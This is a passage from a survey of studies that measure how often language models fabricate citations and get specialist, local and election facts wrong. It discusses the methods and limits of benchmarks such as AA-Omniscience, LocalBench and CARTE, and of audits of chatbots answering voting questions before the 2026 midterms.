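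All ten models did worse on recent work. By Naser's measure, 74.1% of citations were hallucinated in requests for recent papers, compared with 55.0% in requests for seminal ones. Recent papers have had less time to be mentioned elsewhere, and some may have appeared after a model's training ended. Hallucination rates also differed by field, from 26.6% in language processing and AI to 50.1% in structural engineering, where much of the research is published in subscription journals. Naser also cites a study by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression and 28–29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. All three comparisons are consistent with models doing worse where there is less training text.

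The differences are more reliable than the rates. Naser scored each citation from 0 to 100 against its closest match, with 60% of the weight on the title, and counted anything under 80 as hallucinated. Many of those citations were real papers with an incorrect detail. When a model with web search looked up 75 citations that had scored between 65 and 79, it found 71 to be real. Counting citations in that range as real cuts the overall hallucination rate from about 42% to 17%. It also cuts the rate for Claude Haiku 4.5, the worst model under the strict rule, from 56.8% to 22.8%, which leaves Kimi K2.5 with the highest rate.

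The overall rate is also lower than both the recent and the seminal rates, so it must include other, easier prompts. These probably come from the part of the study in which the models picked papers from a list that Naser supplied. The 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, the best of the ten models, therefore likely makes its memory look better than it is.

Naser added a control in which models explained the same topics but were told not to cite any papers. None of the 3,030 responses contained a citation. Naser concludes that the request to cite induces fabrication, but the result mainly shows that the models can follow an instruction not to cite. A better control would ask about the topic without mentioning citations.

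Different models rarely fabricate the same reference. Titles that only one model gave matched a real work 16.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for titles that three or more models gave. Agreement between models is therefore a simple way to filter out fabricated references, but it works poorly for niche work. The real papers that models cited were already widely cited, with a median of at least 359 citations for every model, compared with typical medians of 50 to 100 in these fields. A real but obscure paper that only one model cited would probably be filtered out.

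### Scoring each reference from 0 to 3

Some testers grade how wrong each reference is, rather than only marking it real or fabricated. Seifi and Seyfi (2026) did this in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* for neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and strokes. On 10 March 2026 they asked three chatbots, with browsing switched off, for ten references from 2020 or later on each of ten topics, and told them not to fabricate anything. Two specialists then scored all 300 references without knowing which chatbot produced each one, and agreed on 95.3%. The table gives the number of references at each score, calculated from the published rates.

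| Score | Meaning | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5.3 | Grok-4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fully accurate | 77 | 31 | 27 | 135 |
| 1 | Minor error, such as a typo in a name or page number | 13 | 25 | 7 | 45 |
| 2 | Major error, such as the wrong journal or year | 2 | 17 | 16 | 35 |
| 3 | Completely fabricated | 8 | 27 | 50 | 85 |

Seifi and Seyfi count any score above 0 as a "hallucination", which gives an overall rate of 55.0%. The fabrication rate is 28.3%. GPT-5.3 and Grok-4 have similar hallucination rates, at 69% and 73%, but their errors differ in severity. About two-thirds of Grok-4's faulty references didn't exist, while over a third of GPT-5.3's had only minor errors.

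The sample is too small to be sure of that difference. Each chatbot answered each topic once, and the ten references in an answer tended to be good or bad together. For example, Grok-4 made no errors on one topic and got all ten references wrong on two others. After allowing for this clustering, Seifi and Seyfi found that the gap in fabrication between Grok-4 and GPT-5.3 was not statistically significant, but DeepSeek-V3's lead over both was significant.

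That lead may not carry over to other tasks. In the gap-filling test, the closely related DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a verifiable reference in 45.4% of responses, and only 21.6% of those had the right authors. The neurocritical care prompt let the chatbot pick any ten recent papers on a topic, so it could stick to well-known trials, which isn't possible when filling a gap in a particular passage. A request tied to a particular claim is therefore a better test of niche knowledge.

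Identifiers helped to spot fabricated references but were not enough on their own. The chatbots left out the identifier for 54.1% of the fabricated references and 26.0% of the others. Three fabricated references had a working identifier, so a reader who only clicked the link might have thought they were real. Topaz and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring the identifier to lead to a paper with the same title.

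### References from models that search

The three tests so far relied on memory, but many chatbots now search the web and cite the pages they find, usually by web address. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked whether those addresses work. Their program tried to open each one and, if the page failed to load, looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. If there was a copy, the page had existed and since gone offline; otherwise, they counted it as invented.

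Ten products from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly from 2025, invented between 3.0% and 13.3% of the addresses they gave. The eight models that run a search before answering had a pooled rate of 4.8%. The two "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a long report, had a pooled rate of 10.7%. The higher rate may not be a general weakness of research agents, because nearly three-quarters of the agents' addresses came from Google's product, which invented 13.3%. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, less than most of the simpler systems.

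The method is weakest for obscure sites. It counts a real page as invented if the archive never saved it, and the archive is less likely to have saved a town council's old meeting notice than a page from a national newspaper. These errors raise the rate of invented pages, although Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds.

Broken links are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a tool that checks links and let them revise their answers, the share of links confirmed as broken fell from 4.9–16.0% to under 1%. The tool couldn't classify another 10–20% of links, often because the site blocked automated visits or charged for access. The tool also doesn't check whether a page that loads contains the claim it is cited for.

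### Real references that don't support the claim

A model can cite a real source for a claim the source doesn't support. Fan and colleagues describe an answer that cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The citation details were correct, but the paper's criteria exclude questions whose answers change over time.

HalluHard, their main benchmark, distinguishes this failure from a bad reference. It has 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000. The model has to cite a source for each factual claim, and a second model asks two follow-up questions.

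A judge model then takes up to five claims from each answer in law, research and medicine, and searches for the source cited for each. It opens the full text, including PDFs, and picks out the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. It judges separately whether the reference exists with the right details and whether it supports the claim. An earlier judge that saw only search-result snippets rather than the full text agreed with human annotators on whether sources supported claims about six percentage points less often than this one.

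The table gives the results for research questions, as percentages of the claims checked. Both models date from late 2025. A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either check. The last column shows the claims that cite a sound reference that doesn't support them, calculated by subtracting the bad references from the hallucinated total.

| Model | Bad reference | Claim not supported | Sound reference, claim not supported |
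|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1 | 73.8 | 47.2 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4 | 51.6 | 46.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0 | 29.5 | 22.6 |

Search removed most of the nonexistent references for both models. But it barely reduced how often GPT-5.2-thinking cited real sources that didn't support its claims. Nearly half of its claims still had this problem. With search on, the model would have scored very well on a test that checked only whether the references exist.

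Opus 4.5 did much better, possibly in part because of the kinds of sources it cited. Fan and colleagues found that Claude used more encyclopedia-type pages and GPT used more research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results, so GPT-5.2-thinking may often have cited papers after seeing only a summary.

A claim judged "not supported" may still be true, because the model may have cited the wrong source or the judge may have missed a supporting sentence outside the passages it selected. A supported claim can also be wrong, if the source is mistaken or out of date, or irrelevant to the question. The accuracy of the answers therefore has to be tested separately, even when the citations get a perfect score.

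### Real works that look fabricated

A cited work may be real even if its title matches nothing in the indexes. The gap-filling test used OpenAlex to find 548 real works outside biomedicine, which a search of PubMed alone could easily have missed. A follow-up web search found that 8 of 75 citations that Naser's program had classed as hallucinated were real.

False alarms are a much bigger problem when most references are genuine. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) ran a title-matching program over 17,842 papers from computational linguistics conferences. It flagged 2,950 for at least one reference that might not exist. Manual checks confirmed 295, so nine in ten flagged papers were false alarms, often because the software had misread the PDF. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for citation checkers, notes that the machine-learning conference ICLR also reported a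 significant false-positive rate when it screened submissions automatically.

The risk of mistaking a real reference for a fabricated one is likely to be even higher for local and specialist subjects, because the big indexes often lack county reports, theses, court filings and papers in smaller languages. Before recording a reference to one of these as fabricated, testers should check the relevant library catalogue or archive, or ask the body that supposedly published it.

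### Fabricated references in print

Authors are publishing more references to works that don't exist. An audit led by Topaz found at least one such reference in about one in 2,828 biomedical papers from 2023 and one in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Sakai and colleagues found 20 affected papers in 2024 and 275 in 2025. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Hua and Barbre (2026) confirmed fabricated references in 2.3% of the papers at one computing education conference in 2026.

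Estimates of the number of fabricated references in papers differ widely. The biomedical audit flagged 4,046 references out of 97.1 million, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimates 146,932 for 2025 alone. Yin covered three preprint servers as well as biomedical papers, and counted the rise in unmatched titles above the level before chatbots. The biomedical audit probably missed many fabricated references, because it checked only references with an identifier, and more than half of the fabricated references in the neurocritical care test had none.

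The timing suggests that chatbots are a cause, but an audit of finished papers can't show who or what made up a particular reference. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) lists deliberate manipulation and paper mills (businesses that sell fake research papers) as other possible causes. Sakai and colleagues add that an honest author can copy a bad entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager.

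## Question sets with known answers on specialist and local facts

Looking up a reference shows whether the work exists, but a model can cite a real work and still get the facts wrong. To measure how often its answers are right, testers need questions about real facts and an answer key.

### Building the questions and the key

Most builders draft their questions from documents. Jackson and colleagues built AA-Omniscience, the specialist set with the Faulkner County farm question, from official documentation and well-recognised reference sources. Local facts are more scattered. *LOCALBENCH* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) combines government statistics on US counties with local news stories and posts from local Reddit forums. *CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026) covers the 13 regions of mainland France and Corsica, using French documents from open institutional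 archives.

Builders then have to fix or discard ambiguous drafts. An early AA-Omniscience draft was "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" Many cases do, so the revision specifies the Privy Council case decided in 2020. The system discarded a question about how much copper the Bingham Canyon mine would produce at 70 cents a pound because it was too ambiguous to repair. It also discarded a question about the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation, which tests memory of a web page more than knowledge of Python.

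The answer to a local question also has to depend on the place the question names. Almeida Carneiro and colleagues had their judge model check whether the answer would stay the same if the question named another region. If it would, the question isn't really about the original region.

Builders also have to decide how many questions each subject or place will get. Otherwise those with the most documents will get the most questions. For their statistical questions, Gao and colleagues sampled 60 urban, 60 suburban and 60 rural counties. CARTE is less balanced, with 331 questions on Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur and 107 on Corsica.

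Some sets need more than one answer per question. ElephantBench, from *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), contains facts on which published sources disagree. LocalNewsQA, from *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026), includes questions whose right answer changes with the country.

Language models drafted most of the questions in these sets, because writing thousands by hand is slow. The share of drafts the builders then discarded varied widely between sets.

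| Set | Model that drafted the questions | Drafts | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElephantBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8,254 | 1,094 (13%) |
| LocalNewsQA | GPT-5.4 | 41,002 | 18,700 (46%) |
| CARTE | Gemini 3 Flash | 4,354 | 3,132 (72%) |
| LocalBench, news and Reddit only | o3 | 9,107 | 8,662 (95%) |

These shares are a poor measure of draft quality. LocalBench's share is high because its system sent faulty questions back for rewriting up to three times, while LocalNewsQA's is low partly because the builders kept the same number of questions for every country. CARTE measured quality more directly by having two volunteers check 1,092 of its drafts. They judged 88.8% correct, 7.2% incorrect and 3.9% uncertain.

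The volunteers couldn't check everything, so Almeida Carneiro and colleagues used the models' failures to choose what to check again. After a judge model screened the remaining drafts, 32 models answered the questions that passed. The volunteers researched the 190 questions that fewer than a tenth of the models got right and removed 41, usually because statistical sources conflicted or several answers were defensible. So when nearly every model misses a question, there is a fair chance that the answer key is at fault. This check won't catch a wrong key that matches a common misconception, because models that share the misconception will appear to be right.

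Builders of question sets can keep some questions private. A developer might train a model on published questions, deliberately or by accident, which would raise the model's score without broadening its knowledge. Jackson and colleagues published only 600 of their original 6,000 questions.

### Specialist facts in AA-Omniscience

At its release in November 2025, AA-Omniscience covered 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. One question is who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in the theory of knowledge (Carl Ginet). Models answer closed-book, with a prompt stating that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

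Only three of the 36 models tested at launch had a net score above zero. The other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with a net score of 4.8. GPT-5 was more accurate, at 39% against 36%, but with a hallucination rate of 81%, it got about 49% of all the questions wrong.

The leading model also varied by subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast was sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics, so the overall ranking could have misled someone choosing a model for engineering questions.

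About a year later the scores are far higher. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), an October update by the firm behind the original, dropped questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on the new version, but Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting reaches an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The other measures follow from those two:

- wrong answers: 79 − 67 = 12% of all questions
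- questions not answered correctly: 100 − 79 = 21%
- hallucination rate: 12/21 ≈ 57%

Both published scores are rounded, so the hallucination rate could be from about 51% to 63%. Across that range, Fable 5.2 gives a wrong answer more than half the time when it lacks the right one. But it has the right answer so often that only about 13% of its answers are wrong (12 out of 91, ignoring partial answers).

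Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has a hallucination rate of only 4%. Its accuracy must be much lower than Fable 5.2's. The three highest net scores on the new version are 67, 65 and 64, all from Fable 5.2 at different settings, so Carbon's can be no higher than 64. With a 4% hallucination rate, that limits its accuracy to about 65%:

65.4 − 0.04 × (100 − 65.4) ≈ 64

Its accuracy could be well below this ceiling. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%, although small models usually store far fewer facts than large ones.

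If Carbon's accuracy is 65%, it gets about 1.4% of questions wrong, and it is a better choice than Fable 5.2 when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.3 times the credit for a right one. If its accuracy is 40%, the penalty has to be more than about 4 times the credit.

Artificial Analysis also compared net scores on the public and private questions for 86 models. The correlation was 0.991, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, and models scored an average of 0.2 points lower on the public questions. The average difference is more useful than the correlation, which could still have been close to 1 if every model had gained ten points from training on the public questions. Together, the two figures are good evidence against widespread gains from such training, although one or two models could still have benefited. Some of the agreement is by design, because Jackson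 and colleagues originally chose the public questions so that models would score about the same on them as on the full set.

The public questions are too few to compare subjects, with about 14 per topic in the original version. A hospital that wanted to test a model on one medical speciality would need to write more questions.

The scores have other limits. Builders chose the questions partly because they were hard for models, so 79% isn't an estimate of Fable 5.2's accuracy on specialist questions in general. Many of the original sources come from the US, the UK and other English-speaking countries, and every question was in English. The original marking instructions are also inconsistent. They accept "100.2 million" where the key gives 100 million, but count "28.1 million" as only partly correct where the key gives 28. This probably affects few answers, but a tester who reuses the instructions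 should first decide how to mark numbers that are slightly off.

### Facts on which sources disagree

An answer key with one answer per question hides disagreement between sources. IMDb gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910, while another website gives 27 August, the date of her baptism. ElephantBench tests whether models know both accounts when sources disagree like this.

Pan and colleagues looked for such facts in web pages that a quality filter would normally remove from training data, because they expected models to have seen those pages less often. A language model compared pages on the same subject and flagged contradictions. A second model with web access looked for independent support for each account, and human reviewers checked the results.

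An answer is "complete" if it gives both accounts and nothing incorrect, "partial" if it gives only one, and "failed" if it gives neither or adds something incorrect. Of 32 models available by August 2026, Kimi K3 did best, with 52.4% complete, 45.3% partial and 2.4% failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were close behind. If one account had been enough for a correct answer, all three models would have scored about 97–98%, and the scores would not have shown how often they left the other out.

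Pan and colleagues counted the pages in their collection that supported each account. Models were more likely to give both accounts when the less common one appeared on more pages. When the more common account appeared on more pages, models failed outright less often but gave one-sided answers more often. The models' training data may differ from this collection, so these are only correlations.

The low rates of complete answers need some caution because the questions in the dataset that Tencent released vary a lot in quality. (Several of the paper's authors work at Tencent.) At least ten ask for the worldwide death toll of the 1918 flu, which is not an obscure topic, and their answer keys differ. One key pairs 20 million with 50 million and another pairs 21.5 million with 50 million, so the same sensible answer could count as complete for one question but not for the other.

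Some of the disagreements aren't genuine. Two questions treat 58–40 and 71–27 as conflicting reports of the Senate vote to end debate on Chuck Hagel's nomination as defence secretary. The Senate held two such votes, and each tally is correct for one of them. Other questions list Honolulu and Mombasa as two accounts of Barack Obama's birthplace. A model that correctly answers "Honolulu" gets only partial credit because it omits Mombasa, which comes from a debunked conspiracy theory.

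Partial answers are therefore not always a fault, and Kimi K3's 45.3% probably overstates how often the model leaves out something a reader needs. A better answer key would separate open disputes, different ways of counting and plain errors. A model should report both sides of an open dispute, explain a difference in counting, and either leave out a plain error or say that it is wrong.

### US counties in LocalBench

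LocalBench has 14,782 questions about 526 counties in 49 states. Of these, 6,120 come from census and other official statistics, 4,662 from local news and 4,000 from Reddit. Half of the statistical questions ask for a figure, such as the share of a county's cropland that farmers fertilised in 2022. A typical question from news or Reddit might ask which consulting firm evaluated Athens' zoning in 2025.

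Gao and colleagues tested 13 model set-ups, and the newest models date from 2025. The table shows results for five of these set-ups, as percentages of questions. "Narrative" covers the questions that don't ask for a figure. When a question does ask for one, an answer counts as correct if it is within 2% of the answer key's figure. The wrong and unanswered shares are calculated from the published accuracy and answer rates.

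| Questions | Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative | GPT-4.1 | 47.0 | 53.0 | 0.0 |
| Narrative | GPT-4.1 with search | 35.6 | 57.3 | 7.1 |
| Narrative | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 47.5 | 0.0 |
| Narrative | Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 56.8 | 34.9 | 8.3 |
| Numerical | GPT-4o | 6.2 | 33.6 | 60.2 |
| Numerical | GPT-4.1 | 6.2 | 93.8 | 0.0 |
| Numerical | GPT-4.1 with search | 15.5 | 76.5 | 8.0 |
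| Numerical | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.8 | 87.2 | 0.0 |
| Numerical | Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 12.8 | 87.2 | 0.0 |

The best results were 56.8% on narrative questions and 15.5% on numerical ones, both with web search. On narrative questions, search helped Gemini 2.5 Pro mainly by making it decline more often. Its correct answers rose by 4.3 points and its wrong answers fell by 12.6 points. GPT-4.1 did worse with search on narrative questions but better on numerical ones. The two models used different search services, so the difference in their results could come from either the models or the pages they found.

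Gao and colleagues report a larger gain of 13.6 points for Gemini on narrative questions. That figure matches the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro with search (56.8) and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash without it (43.2), so it appears to reflect both search and a better model.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had the same accuracy on numerical questions, but GPT-4o declined to answer most of them and gave about a third as many wrong answers. This made GPT-4o much safer for looking up county figures.

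The differences between scores are less certain than the decimal places imply. Every published percentage for these questions matches a whole number out of 226 (15.5% is 35 of 226), which suggests that the scores come from a sample of that size. If so, 15.5% and 12.8% differ by only six questions.

### French regions in CARTE

CARTE has 3,132 multiple-choice questions on 12 themes, from farming to regional French, which Almeida Carneiro and colleagues used to map models' accuracy across France. Their main results come from 32 open-weight models, which anyone can download. These models have at most about 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), fewer than the models behind most chatbots people use.

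The published scores of all 32 models were, on average, highest for Île-de-France, the region around Paris, and lowest for Centre-Val de Loire, with a gap of about twelve percentage points. Luciole-23B, a French model, did best overall. The table gives a few of the results.

| Area | Questions | Average of 32 models | Luciole-23B |
|---|---|---|---|
| France as a whole | 141 | 68.0% | 88.7% |
| Île-de-France | 324 | 63.5% | 81.2% |
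| Corsica | 107 | 60.2% | 77.6% |
| Grand Est | 246 | 59.2% | 77.2% |
| Centre-Val de Loire | 137 | 51.7% | 65.0% |

Almeida Carneiro and colleagues attribute the regional pattern to the amount of training text about each region. That is plausible for Paris, but Corsica has the second-highest average of the 13 regions despite having by far the smallest population. People may write more about Corsica than its size would suggest because of its distinctive language and culture.

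The mix of questions may also explain part of the gap. Population statistics are among the topics on which the models do worst, and they make up 15% of the questions on Centre-Val de Loire but only 5% of those on Île-de-France. The models do best on institutions and governance, which makes up 4% of the questions on Centre-Val de Loire and 13% of those on Île-de-France. A fair comparison would use the same number of questions on each topic for every region.

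Newer and larger models do much better. Averaged over three prompt versions, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 95.2% and GLM-5.3 scored 85.4%, compared with 75.6% for Luciole-23B. The gap is widest on the hard questions, which fewer than 40% of the open-weight models answered correctly. With no worked examples in the prompt, Gemini 3.8 Flash got 88.8% of these right, GLM-5.3 68.5% and Luciole-23B 37.2%.

Gemini may have had an advantage on CARTE, since an earlier Gemini model drafted the questions. Evidence from other sets suggests that models don't always benefit in this way. GPT-5 wrote the original AA-Omniscience questions and didn't come first, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote and marked ElephantBench and finished fifth. Testers could check this for CARTE by having a different model write half of the questions from the same documents and seeing whether Gemini's lead shrinks.

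Multiple choice also makes the questions easier than the ones people ask. A model may pick the right town from four plausible options without being able to name it unprompted. The fifth option, "I don't know", counts as wrong, so the scoring rewards guessing.

### The same question in two countries

People often ask questions without saying where they live. "When does the school year start?" has different answers in the US and Australia, and a model that always gives the American answer will mislead Australians, even if it can answer correctly for either country when the country is named.

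LocalNewsQA has 17,000 questions that name one of 17 countries and 1,700 that don't name a country. The tester asks each of the 1,700 about one country and then another, with the same answer options both times. One such question is which department usually publishes the census. The right answer is the Department of Census and Statistics for Sri Lanka and the Office of the Registrar General and Census Commissioner for India. A model passes only if it chooses the right answer for both countries.

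Testing the countries separately could hide this failure. A model that always gave the Indian answer, whatever the country, would still get half the marks on the census pair.

Mukherjee and colleagues measured how often their own small research models switched answers correctly. The rate was 6–8% for models with 1 billion parameters and 21–24% for models with 3 billion. At each size, the higher rate came from a model trained on text labelled with its web address, country and continent. These models are far smaller than those in current chatbots, so the results are more useful as an example of how to run the test than as a prediction of how a chatbot would do.

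The paired questions were also harder to write. Three annotators reviewed 50 questions of each kind. A majority accepted all 50 questions that named a country, but only 46 of the paired ones. In three of the four rejected questions, the answer depended too weakly on the country.

### Uneven coverage across specialist and local facts

Overall accuracy on these sets can't show whether models know specialist subjects better than local ones. AA-Omniscience uses questions chosen to be hard for strong models and requires written answers, CARTE is multiple choice, and the LocalBench results come from older models. Differences in accuracy within a set are more informative.

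In the local sets, the kind of fact seems to matter at least as much as the place. Without search, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 52.5% of LocalBench's narrative questions right and 12.8% of its numerical ones, a gap of about 40 points, compared with twelve between regions in CARTE. The models tested on CARTE were also weak on population statistics. In ElephantBench, models gave both accounts for 38.7% of facts about people, organisations and events, 12.0% of those about government and civic affairs, and 6.2% of those about consumer products. Pan and colleagues suggest that vote counts, prices and precise dates appear less often in training text than facts about well-known people.

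Part of this difference comes from marking. A judge model can accept many wordings of a narrative answer, but a figure for a county's income counts as wrong whether it is off by 3% or by half. Testers could record how far off each figure is, because a large error would mislead a user much more than a small one.

Switching models may help more with specialist subjects than with local ones. When AA-Omniscience came out, different models scored highest in different domains, whereas all three groups of models in CARTE tended to be weak on the same regions. This comparison is only suggestive, because a model can lead in law and still do worse on law than on health. Artificial Analysis's domain chart compares models within each domain and doesn't show which domain is hardest.

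If a user could always pick the best answer from the 32 models in ElephantBench, complete answers would rise from 52.4% to 81.2%. No model gave both accounts for the remaining 206 questions.

### Short questions, ageing keys and everyday use

The questions in these sets are more precise than the ones people ask. They specify the case, year or software version and require only a short answer. In everyday use, someone might ask how to appeal a property valuation and get several paragraphs that name the right office but give the wrong deadline. A test that asked only for the office would mark that model correct. To test longer answers, a tester would have to list every fact the person needs and check each one.

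Most of these sets are also closed-book. In LocalBench, search improved some results and worsened others, so testers can't simply adjust closed-book scores upwards for chatbots that search. To find out how a product behaves, they have to test it with its normal search settings.

A date in the question keeps the answer key valid for longer. The figure for a county's fertilised cropland in 2022 should stay the same unless the agency revises it, but the answer to "Who chairs the county board?" can change at the next election. But dated questions may test old facts that few people need. LocalBench's news stories run from April 2020 to December 2021, and fewer than 2% of the original AA-Omniscience questions concern information first available in 2025. For facts that change often, such as opening hours or a voting deadline, testers have to check the key against the official source on the day they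 run the test.

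## Audits of public chatbots on voting rules and public information

In an audit, testers ask publicly available chatbots questions and check the answers. Unlike a closed-book benchmark, an audit tests the whole product, including its web search, the company's standing instructions and any safeguards for sensitive subjects.

Voting rules suit audits well because testers can write an answer key from official sources, but the rules vary by state and sometimes by county, and they change. For example, in elections with a federal race, Arizona used to give voters five business days after Election Day to fix a ballot signature that officials couldn't verify. For 2026 the limit was five calendar days, which by a simple count moved the deadline from 10 November to 8 November. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, found that five of the six models they tested gave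 the old deadline at least once.

### Seven chatbots before the 2026 midterms

Dewey Square Group, a public affairs firm, audited seven products for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good during the 2026 US midterm campaign. The products were ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode. The researchers used common searches from Google's autocomplete suggestions, word for word. Their questions covered voting rules and every candidate in 63 close races for the House, the Senate and state governorships.

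*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), by the nonprofit's founder, summarises the results up to late October, covering 151,872 answers. In a sample of October's answers on voting logistics, 13.9% stated a fact that was wrong or outdated, and 5.9% had a problem that could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Across questions of all kinds, 5.1% of answers had a clear factual error, and 10.9% had either a clear error or a misleading claim.

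The products differed widely. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If the sample had the same number of answers from each product, the other four averaged about 7%:

(7 × 13.9 − 33.3 − 25 − 10) / 4 ≈ 7

So the 13.9% doesn't describe any particular product well. It also doesn't measure the average voter's risk, because some products have many more users than others. ChatGPT is by far the most popular chatbot in the US, where 44% of adults report using it, according to a Pew survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026).

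### The dispute over Claude's interface

NPR covered the audit the day before the election in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), and Anthropic objected to how the researchers had tested Claude. Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), gives both sides. Anthropic pointed out that part of the testing used its API, the interface developers use to connect their own programs to a model, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that a separate internal check had found Claude's API and web answers comparable.

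The objection is reasonable in principle. On Claude.ai, Anthropic adds its own default instructions and puts a link to a trusted partner site below many election answers. A program that connects through the API doesn't necessarily get either.

Timing may explain some of the disagreement. EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) reported on 17 October that Anthropic was due to add official state voting information to Claude.ai later that month. If the nonprofit compared the interfaces before the feature was added, its result might no longer hold for Claude.ai.

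The nonprofit could help settle the matter by putting the same questions to both interfaces on the same day, then publishing the paired answers and how often one was right and the other wrong. Similar error rates aren't quite enough, because each interface could get a different third of the questions wrong. The dispute matters much more for Claude's ranking than for the overall result. Leaving Claude out would lower the 13.9% to about 11%, again assuming equal numbers of answers.

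In January 2024, about 50 election officials, researchers and other experts tested five models through developer interfaces. A majority of the testers rated about half of the responses inaccurate, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. PBS reported that four of the five models wrongly indicated that Nevada voters couldn't register in the last weeks before an election. The organisers acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that developer interfaces don't always give the same answers as the web chatbots. Testers keep using these interfaces because a program can send thousands of questions through them.

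### English and Spanish answers in ten states

De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni did their audit for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. In June 2026 they tested six models on ten states. For each state, they used 15 questions that a voter might ask and 5 leading questions based on false or disputed claims. They asked all 20 in English and Spanish and collected 2,400 responses. Web search was on, and each request appeared to come from the state in question. They accessed five of the models through developer interfaces, so Anthropic's objection applies here too. For the sixth, Meta's Muse Spark, they typed the questions into Meta's own chatbot.

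The answer key listed everything a voter would need, including deadlines and exceptions. The table gives the share of voter questions that each model answered accurately and completely. Grok's and Claude's Spanish figures, and the upper limit for Gemini, come from the published drops.

| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | under 64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | about 56% |
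| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | about 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 40% |
| Muse Spark | 61% | 38% |
| All six | 71% | 55% |

In English, 12% of the answers were outdated or inaccurate and 16% were incomplete or unclear. De la Fuente and colleagues describe the 12% as the share that could meaningfully mislead voters, but their marking rules suggest a higher figure. They define an incomplete answer as one whose main point is right but which could still leave a voter with a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. Some incomplete answers only lacked a useful detail, so the share that could cause someone to lose their vote is probably between 12% and 29%.

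Outdated and inaccurate answers rose to 18% in Spanish, but nearly two-thirds of the drop in accuracy came from incomplete answers. For "Can I vote by mail?", 77% of English answers were complete, compared with 42% of Spanish ones. The Spanish answers were about as long as the English ones, so brevity doesn't explain the gap. Literal translation caused some of the problems, such as confusing polling places with county election offices.

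Another possible cause is that the models searched less often in Spanish. Only a third of the answers that cited no sources were complete, and among those in Spanish, fewer than one in ten were. On the leading questions, one in six Spanish responses cited nothing, compared with about 3% of English ones. If voter questions followed the same pattern, getting the models to search every time might close part of the gap.

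Innovating for the Public Good asked its seven products four voting questions in Spanish for Arizona, Nevada and Texas. A refusal, an error message or nothing came back 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Refusals were rare in the ten-state audit. The mix of products may explain the difference, since Google's AI Overviews don't appear for every search. Only 15% of the official sources cited in the Spanish answers were in Spanish, which makes the answers harder for some voters to check.

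On the leading questions, the models refuted the false or misleading claim nearly as often in Spanish (89% of responses) as in English (91%). They did best on well-known fraud claims that journalists had already checked, but five of the six failed to refute a claim about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina. A model's success at refuting well-known false claims is therefore weak evidence that it will refute local ones.

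The wording of a question also affected which facts the models gave. Utah asks for four digits of an identification number on mail ballots, but in 2026 officials could still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When the question was about this rule, 10 of 12 responses mentioned the signature check. Across three broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 of 36 responses mentioned the digits, and 4 of those 9 explained the signature check. A benchmark of narrow questions would miss these omissions.

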